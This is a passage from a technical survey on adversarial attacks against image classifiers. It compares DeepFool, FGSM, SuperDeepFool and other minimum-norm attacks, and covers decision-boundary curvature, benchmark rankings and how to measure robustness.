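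They measured curvature on 50 of the images, at boundary points along the first ten directions. For this they trained networks with smooth units in place of ReLU, so that second derivatives exist. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Three patterns stood out:

- The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial version than between two test images.
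- It was more curved within the subspaces that the search had found than within random ones.
- Adversarial training flattened it in the full space and in the adversarial subspaces, with a smaller effect in random subspaces.

In the ordinary networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from them. The 2017 study also found mostly negative curvature, but the signs are hard to compare. If its formula is taken literally, with the image's own class first, it has no minus sign, so a negative value would mean the boundary curves around the image.

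The type of training mattered more than architecture or clean accuracy. The WideResNet results were similar, although the curvature check used only ten images. The MNIST trends were also broadly similar, with some exceptions. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, because many boundary points lie close to the limits on pixel values. Within adversarial subspaces, the adversarially trained network also had more curvature on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

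Adversarial training usually increased the variety of classes along the 50 directions. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is higher when more classes appear and when they appear equally often. For cats, entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 on the ResNet but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 on the WideResNet, where it rose for only six of the ten classes. The researchers interpret greater variety as a sign that the nearby classes have less to do with similarity of meaning. For DeepFool, greater variety means that more classes lie at similar distances, so small errors in its estimates are more likely to change the target.

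### Which earlier curvature estimates hold up

Paiton and colleagues also tested their own formula and earlier ones on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. Their formula was correct to within rounding error, but two earlier ones were not.

The first comes from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). It projects the second-derivative matrix onto the directions along the boundary, but the result still has d rows and columns instead of d−1, which adds a curvature of zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In every test, the reported average error equals 1/r divided by the number of dimensions, exactly what one extra zero would produce. This error is negligible for an image with thousands of pixel values.

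The second formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, uses I − ∇f∇fᵀ as its projection, where I is the identity matrix. This expression is a projection only if the gradient ∇f has length 1. On a sphere of radius 10 in five dimensions, where the correct value is 0.1, the average error was about 79,000. The same expression appears in the 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues.

Even so, the finding that most directions are flat still holds. The faulty expression leaves directions along the boundary unchanged, so the correct matrix is the faulty one with one row and column removed. Removing them can change the number of large curvatures by at most two, by a standard result on eigenvalues (Cauchy interlacing). The error could still distort the values of the largest curvatures. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the right values in practice, for instance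 if their code normalised the gradient.

The 2018 study of adversarial training measured the curvature of the cross-entropy loss rather than that of the decision boundary. Its main result was flattening, which the new boundary measurements also show.

### How much of the input space lies near a boundary

Besides the boundary's curvature, studies have measured how close inputs lie to it. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track the average distance from images to the boundary during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while test error was still improving. Adversarial training greatly reduced this decline. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary. Misclassified images were closer to it than correctly classified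 ones, and the boundary moved even closer to them during training.

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the size of the boundary, which they call its volume. For a small distance t, the region within t of the boundary has a volume roughly proportional to t times the size of the boundary. They sample random points, attack each with a small FGSM step, and use the successes to estimate how much of the space lies in this region. They sample from the whole input space, around the training data, and between the classes. In convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training, more accurate networks had smaller boundaries. This relationship was less stable in fully connected networks.

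The measurement depends on FGSM finding the boundary whenever it is within reach. If the step fails, the point is counted as far away, even if the boundary is close in another direction. Keeping the budget small limits this error. Burfitt and colleagues found that, after long training, the loss gradient was often zero in practice at points far from the boundary, and they recommend a different attack in that case. Without these precautions, a network with vanishing gradients or a strongly curved boundary could appear to have a smaller boundary than it does.

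Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study the same quantity theoretically for two classes. They define B_r as the probability that an input has a differently labelled point within distance r. They then compare a classifier's error under attack with the error of the best possible classifier without an attack. The difference is at least half the sum of B_r and the classifier's extra error without an attack, and at most the whole sum. An attack of size r can therefore do much harm to an accurate classifier only if many inputs lie within r of its boundary.

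Near a smooth, flat boundary, B_r is roughly proportional to r. Zhang and colleagues show that it can shrink much more slowly as r decreases if the true probability of a class changes abruptly in even one direction. In one of their cases, the best achievable extra error from attacks is proportional to r^(2/3), so making the attack 1,000 times smaller reduces that error only 100-fold. The rate depends only on the direction in which the probability is least smooth, although smoothness in the other directions makes the classifier easier to learn from data. These results are worst cases over a family of possible distributions, so they show what smoothness can guarantee but do not measure any particular network.

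### When one gradient step is enough

In theory, one gradient step reaches the boundary if the gradient hardly changes along the way. A wide network with random, untrained weights meets this condition. Suppose it has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its logit gap is the sum of their outputs with random signs, divided by the square root of the number of units. The input has length √d, and each weight has variance 1/d, so each unit receives a signal of typical size 1.

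The gap then has a typical size of about 0.7, and so does the length of its gradient. Dividing one by the other gives a typical distance to the linearised boundary of about 1, which is tiny compared with the input's length of 55 when d = 3,072. A step of length 1 changes the signal to each unit by only about 1/√d, or 0.018. Only units whose signals were already that close to zero, about 0.6% of the total, can switch on or off. Their outputs are close to zero too, so switching them barely changes the gap. A single ℓ2 gradient step slightly longer than the estimate therefore changes the label with high probability, and the approximation improves as d grows.

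The network in this example has a kink for every unit, but it is nearly linear over the short distance that matters to the attack. MALT relies on a similar assumption about trained networks when it ranks targets only once, at the start.

Depth can make decision boundaries less flat. *Exponential expressivity* shows that in some deep random networks, the largest principal curvature of the boundary grows exponentially with the number of layers. Training can also add curvature in the directions the network uses most, and gradient attacks move mainly in those directions.

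### Errors that a single step misses

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared single-step and iterated attacks on their CIFAR-10 network before and after the extra training on DeepFool examples. The table shows the network's accuracy under these attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
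| After extra training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On nearly 38% of the test images, FGSM missed errors that PGD found on the original network. After the extra training, the difference fell to about 4 points. Both networks have ten classes, so FGSM averages over nine gradient differences on both. The drop therefore suggests that curvature was the main reason FGSM missed those errors on the original network. However, training also changes the logits, and thus the weights in that average, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of curvature.

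If the gap falls and then rises again, a single full-sized step can pass over the region where the label is wrong. Suppose the gap along the FGSM direction is 0.2 − 12t + 120t², where t is the change to each pixel. The label is wrong for t between about 0.021 and 0.079. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 goes straight to t = 0.1, where the gap is back to 0.2, so the attack fails. An iterated attack with steps of 0.02 crosses the boundary on its second step.

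Training on FGSM examples can create this pattern. The training loss depends on the network's outputs at the end of the full step, so training can reduce it by bending the loss surface until the gap recovers at that point, without making the network robust to smaller steps. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD suddenly collapses during training while accuracy against FGSM stays high or improves, so monitoring only FGSM accuracy would miss the problem.

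Mixup, which trains networks on blends of images and their labels, produces a less extreme difference between the two kinds of attack. Jetley and colleagues note that it makes networks more resistant to single gradient-sign steps but no more robust to iterated ones. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM may have the same weakness, because its lower error rate under FGSM does not show how it would have handled smaller, repeated steps.

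Several changes to training make this failure less likely. PGD examples come from many points within the budget, so the model can't lower the loss just by recovering at the end of one large step. DeepFool examples lie just past the boundary, wherever it is, instead of at a fixed distance. A penalty on changes in the gradient, as in CURE, directly discourages the bending. Running a few steps of PGD on held-out images during training reveals a collapse soon after it happens.

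## How do the attacks compare in success rate and perturbation size?

DeepFool usually finds smaller perturbations than FGSM, but the first published comparison made the difference look larger than it is. Newer attacks find perturbations smaller than DeepFool's, often by a third or more. The size of these differences depends on the norm, the network, and whether an attack may use a different perturbation size for each image.

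### The original DeepFool experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The table shows the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 length to that of the image, with the running time per image in brackets.

| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
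| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

FGSM's perturbations were about four to five times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 and 25 times as large on ImageNet. For LeNet on MNIST, the average FGSM perturbation had the same norm as the image. DeepFool took 4 to 10 times as long to run as FGSM. L-BFGS took more than 30 times as long as DeepFool and found slightly larger perturbations.

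The gap was smaller in the ℓ∞ norm, where the researchers used the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and divided the perturbation size by the image's largest pixel value.

| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

### How much of the gap comes from direction

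DeepFool computed a separate perturbation size for each image, while FGSM used the same ε for all images, set just high enough to cause errors on 90% of them. Most images therefore received a larger FGSM perturbation than was needed to misclassify them.

Using one ε for every image, rather than adapting the size to each image, can by itself produce a large gap in perturbation size. Suppose two attacks use identical directions, and the size needed to change the label is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attack that adapts to each image has an average size of 0.5, but a single size that works on 90% of the images has to be 0.9, which is 1.8 times as large. If the sizes follow an exponential distribution, where most are small and a few are very large, the ratio is ln 10, or about 2.3. The measured ℓ∞ ratios run from 1.9 to 3.0, so the shared ε could explain most of the gap in that norm.

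Measuring FGSM's sign steps in ℓ2 widens the gap. For the four networks tested in both norms, the ℓ2 ratio is 1.3 to 2.3 times the ℓ∞ ratio.

A fairer comparison finds the smallest ε that fools the network on each image. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge did this for FGSM on five networks in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), using 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 for ImageNet. They reported the median squared change per pixel. The table shows the square roots, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

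| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | FGSM divided by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.205 | 0.066 | 0.047 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.0050 | 0.0024 | 0.0027 | 2.1 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.0010 | 0.00044 | 0.00075 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0010 | 0.00027 | 0.00047 | 3.7 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.0010 | 0.00023 | 0.00028 | 4.3 |

The ImageNet ratios are probably too high. FGSM's figure is almost exactly 0.001 on all three ImageNet networks and 0.005 on CIFAR-10, as expected if the search tried values of ε in steps of 0.001. That search could not return anything below 0.001, even if a smaller ε would have worked.

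These figures also measure FGSM in ℓ2. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) avoids both problems by reporting a median perturbation size for each attack in the norm it was designed for. On an ordinary convolutional network, the median ℓ2 size was 1.4 for a single step along the gradient and 1.2 for DeepFool. In ℓ∞, it was 0.10 for FGSM and 0.08 for DeepFool.

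On one MNIST network, DeepFool's advantage was a factor of about 1.2, compared with 5 for LeNet in the original ℓ2 table. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the original gap came from the shared ε and the choice of norm. DeepFool also recomputes its direction after each step, so the factor of 1.2 is not entirely due to choosing a better class.

The ImageNet gaps are harder to explain. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, so FGSM's averaging could matter more there than on MNIST. But the original ℓ∞ comparison did not include ImageNet, and the search by Brendel and colleagues seems to have been too coarse.

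### SuperDeepFool's extra projection

DeepFool's perturbations are too long because they overshoot the boundary and don't cross it perpendicularly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal on three CIFAR-10 networks. A perpendicular crossing would give a cosine of 1. They found 0.89 (about 27 degrees) on a small LeNet, but only 0.14 (about 82 degrees) on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 (about 78 degrees) on a WideResNet-28-10.

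SuperDeepFool corrects the direction with an extra step. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes, at a point z. It then computes w, the gradient of the new class's logit at z minus that of the original class's logit, and projects the perturbation onto w:

r = ((z − x)·w / ‖w‖₂²) w

The new perturbation points along w, and its length is the old length times the cosine of the angle between the old perturbation and w. A minimal perturbation is already parallel to w, so the projection would leave it unchanged. If the projected point is back in the original class's region, the attack repeats DeepFool and the projection from there until the projected point has a different label. A search along the final direction then removes any remaining overshoot.

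The earlier two-pixel example with f = 2 − x₁ − x₂² shows the effect. From (0, 0.5), DeepFool moves to (0.875, 1.375), a distance of 1.24. At that point w is (1, 2.75), while DeepFool moved along (1, 1). Projecting DeepFool's perturbation onto w gives (0.383, 1.054), which has length 1.12 and still crosses the boundary. Searching along this direction for the crossing point reduces the length to 0.858, which matches the true minimum to three decimal places. The same search along DeepFool's original direction gives 0.93.

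The researchers tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps and projections on a small CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Median ℓ2 size | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| One DeepFool step, then one projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| One DeepFool step, then three projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| Three DeepFool steps, then one projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the label changes, then one projection | 0.10 | 32 |

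The last version, SuperDeepFool, cut the median perturbation size by a third but used slightly more than twice as many gradients. Three projections in a row did worse than one, perhaps because each projection shortens the perturbation and can undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

SuperDeepFool raised the cosine to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the WideResNet. These values are much better than DeepFool's, but they still correspond to angles of about 44 and 37 degrees, so many of SuperDeepFool's perturbations are probably not minimal either. The paper proves convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not for the two combined.

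### Other minimum-norm attacks

Several other attacks look for minimal perturbations without relying on DeepFool's distance formula:

- Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss based on the logit gap. It repeats the optimisation with different weights, which makes it slow.
- DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", follows the gradient but sets the perturbation's length separately. It shortens the perturbation after a success and lengthens it after a failure.
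- FMN extends the idea behind DDN to other norms.
- ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for optimisation with constraints, and adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs.

FAB projects onto linearised boundaries, as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the result back towards the original image.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks with DeepFool and SuperDeepFool. The table shows median ℓ2 perturbation sizes, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The MNIST network was trained with IBP, a method designed to make a network's robustness easier to certify.

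| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | MNIST, IBP network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) | failed on 95% of images |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
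| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) |

SuperDeepFool's main advantage over the best of the other attacks is its speed. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its perturbations were only slightly smaller than ALMA's or FAB's, but it needed far fewer gradients. On the IBP network, ALMA found perturbations 8% smaller than SuperDeepFool's but used about 20 times as many gradients. SuperDeepFool also has no iteration count to choose. Cutting FMN's iterations from 1,000 to 100 on the IBP network lowered its success rate from 89% to 68%, and the same change made ALMA's median perturbation four times as large.

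An ℓ∞ version of SuperDeepFool also found smaller perturbations than three other attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its median perturbation size was 0.019, compared with 0.024 for FMN, 0.025 for FAB and 0.031 for DeepFool.

The developers ran these tests themselves. The paper lists DeepFool's perturbation size for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 as 0.26 in one table and 0.19 in another.

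Results from Brendel and colleagues allow a partial check of the DeepFool figures in the SuperDeepFool paper. Converting their per-pixel figures into ℓ2 lengths gives about 0.13 for DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design as the one in the SuperDeepFool variants table, where DeepFool scored 0.15. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, however, the conversion gives about 0.11, assuming the usual 224×224 images, while the SuperDeepFool paper reports 0.31. The trained weights, test images and code all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. If 0.11 is closer to what DeepFool normally achieves, SuperDeepFool's advantage on this network is modest rather than threefold.

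The two papers also report conflicting results for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Brendel and colleagues ran it with its default settings and found that DeepFool's perturbations were smaller on four of the five networks.

### An independent ranking

AttackBench compares attacks under more uniform conditions. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and limited each to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, they searched for the smallest successful ε on each image. In ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has found one value that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them.

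AttackBench scores each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. If ε₀ is the largest of these smallest sizes and ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, the score is

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where A is the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best perturbations found. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀.

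When the network classifies every unperturbed image correctly, A is the average perturbation size, with any size above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Suppose the best sizes for three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so A* is 0.2 and ε₀ is 0.3. An attack that needs twice these sizes has an A of (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.267 and scores 33%. Adding a fourth image with a best size of 1 raises the same attack's score to 75%. Because a few very robust images can raise the scores of weak attacks, the scores are hard to translate into perturbation sizes, though they are useful for ranking attacks on one network.

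The table shows the highest score among the implementations of each attack on two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with extra data.

| Attack | Ordinary, ℓ2 | Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | Ordinary, ℓ∞ | Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 98.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 98.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | not tested | not tested |
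| FMN | 97.6% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0% | 95.5% | 61.0% | 94.9% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 59.7% |
| Single gradient step | 45.5% | 36.0% | 56.2% | 60.3% |

DeepFool and FGSM perform far worse than the stronger attacks. Targeted APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but with a search over ε it does as well as the attacks designed to find minimal perturbations. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step size, and none uses a fixed step size. The benchmark dates from 2024 and does not include SuperDeepFool.

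In ℓ2, DeepFool beat the single gradient step on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks. In ℓ∞, it beat FGSM only on the ordinary network, and FGSM's average score over all five was 62.9%, compared with 46.8% for DeepFool.

Two networks account for most of that difference. The first has a defence that makes gradients misleading. On this network, DeepFool scored 0.9% and FGSM 51.8%. FAB, which also estimates distances from gradients, scored 4.3%. The second network was trained to generalise to unseen attacks. There, DeepFool scored 27.0% and FGSM 62.1%.

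FGSM probably does better in these tests because of the search over ε, not because its direction is better. DeepFool calculates its step length from the logit gap and the local slope, so a misleading slope can make the step far too long. It stops at the first success without trying a shorter step, whereas FGSM's search tries several lengths and keeps the shortest that works. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that adding a search to DeepFool cut its ℓ2 perturbation sizes by 15% to 19% on three adversarially trained networks.

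The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. On the ordinary network in ℓ2, DeepFool scored 67.2% with the Foolbox library but 47.9% with ART, whose version used up all 2,000 passes and failed on 22% of the images. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, APGD scored 97.0% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% with its original code, which used cross-entropy.

### How close the attacks come to the true minimum

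AttackBench measures attacks against the smallest perturbations found so far, which may be larger than the true minimum. For a small ReLU network, an exact solver can find the true minimum. The network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units are on, so the solver can search each region for the boundary point nearest the original input, then keep the closest one overall.

The earlier example with f = 1 − x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 2 max(0, x₁ − 0.5) has only one ReLU unit, so there are two activation patterns to check. At the starting point (0, 0), the unit is off, and the linearised boundary is 0.857 away. But the nearest point on that line has x₁ = 0.735, where the unit is on and the linear formula no longer holds. Within the region where the unit is off, the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.833), at a distance of 0.972. This is also the nearest boundary point in the region where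 the unit is on, so 0.972 is the exact minimum. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so exact solutions are practical mainly for small networks.

For other classifiers, a proven lower bound on perturbation size can show how far an attack might be from the minimum. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* derives such a bound for a classifier called ABS, which learns a model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best reproduces the image. The mean lower bound on the ℓ2 size was 0.69, while the median of the smallest perturbations found was 2.3. That is about three times larger, though comparing a mean with a median is only a rough guide. The bound assumes that an optimiser has found a global minimum, which the researchers could only check approximately.

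Agreement between different attacks is weaker evidence, but much easier to obtain. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report median perturbation sizes between 1.34 and 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and five other attacks on an ordinary MNIST network. These attacks work in different ways, so they are unlikely to all miss much smaller perturbations on most images. On the IBP network, the medians range from 1.26 to 5.31, so at least some of the attacks were far from the minimum.

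### When a weak attack misjudges a network

A weak attack often overestimates robustness by different factors for different networks, so comparisons between networks that rely on it may be invalid.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for five more epochs on either DeepFool or FGSM images, then used DeepFool to measure the change in robustness. Training on DeepFool images increased robustness by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for the NIN network on CIFAR-10. Training on FGSM images sometimes reduced robustness, and it raised NIN's test error on clean images to 21.2%, compared with 11.2% after training on DeepFool images.

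They suspected that the FGSM images were too heavily perturbed, since a large enough change can turn a 1 into a 7. To test this, they doubled and tripled the size of the DeepFool perturbations used for training, and the networks became less robust.

They then trained NIN on FGSM images with a much lower learning rate and measured its robustness after each epoch with both attacks. FGSM overestimated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first epoch. The two attacks can therefore lead to different conclusions, although treating DeepFool as the correct measure assumes that its errors stayed about the same during training.

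A weaker attack can exaggerate how much a design change improves robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Measured with DeepFool, max-pooling raised the median perturbation size from 0.40 to 0.90. With SuperDeepFool, the size rose only from 0.16 to 0.21, and with ALMA from 0.19 to 0.23. A study that relied on DeepFool would conclude that max-pooling more than doubles robustness, while the stronger attacks show an improvement of about 20% to 30%.

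The error was even larger on an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. In the 2018 MNIST study, DeepFool's median ℓ2 perturbation on this network was 9.0, but the Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues needed only 1.4. The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It starts from a heavily perturbed image that the network already misclassifies, then takes random steps along the boundary that bring it closer to the original image. Its success suggests that the network's gradients gave DeepFool poor directions. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 91% under DeepFool and 35% under the strongest attack for each image.

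### Which measure answers which question

The success rate at a fixed budget is the right measure when there is a real limit on the size of the perturbation. If the limit is arbitrary, the choice can decide which network looks more robust. Madry and colleagues trained their network specifically for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In the 2018 MNIST study, its accuracy at that budget was 88%, compared with 77% for a version of ABS that first turns every pixel black or white. At a budget of 0.35, the ABS version was more accurate, and its median perturbation was also larger (0.44 compared with 0.34).

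The median perturbation size shows how far a typical image is from an error and doesn't require a budget, but it doesn't show how the attack performs on the most robust half of the images. In the same study, two versions of an iterated ℓ2 attack both had a median of 1.1 on the ordinary network. At a budget of 1.5, the version with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 13%, and the one with numerically estimated gradients reduced it only to 37%.

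The mean perturbation size includes every image, but a few very large perturbations can dominate it, and it is undefined if the attack fails on any image. Images that the network misclassifies before the attack also need to be treated consistently. In the MNIST study, these images count as having a perturbation size of zero, which lowers the median for less accurate networks.

The curve of success rate against perturbation size shows results for both the typical image and the most robust ones. Producing it for FGSM takes little compute, since the search in AttackBench needed only about 20 gradient computations per image.
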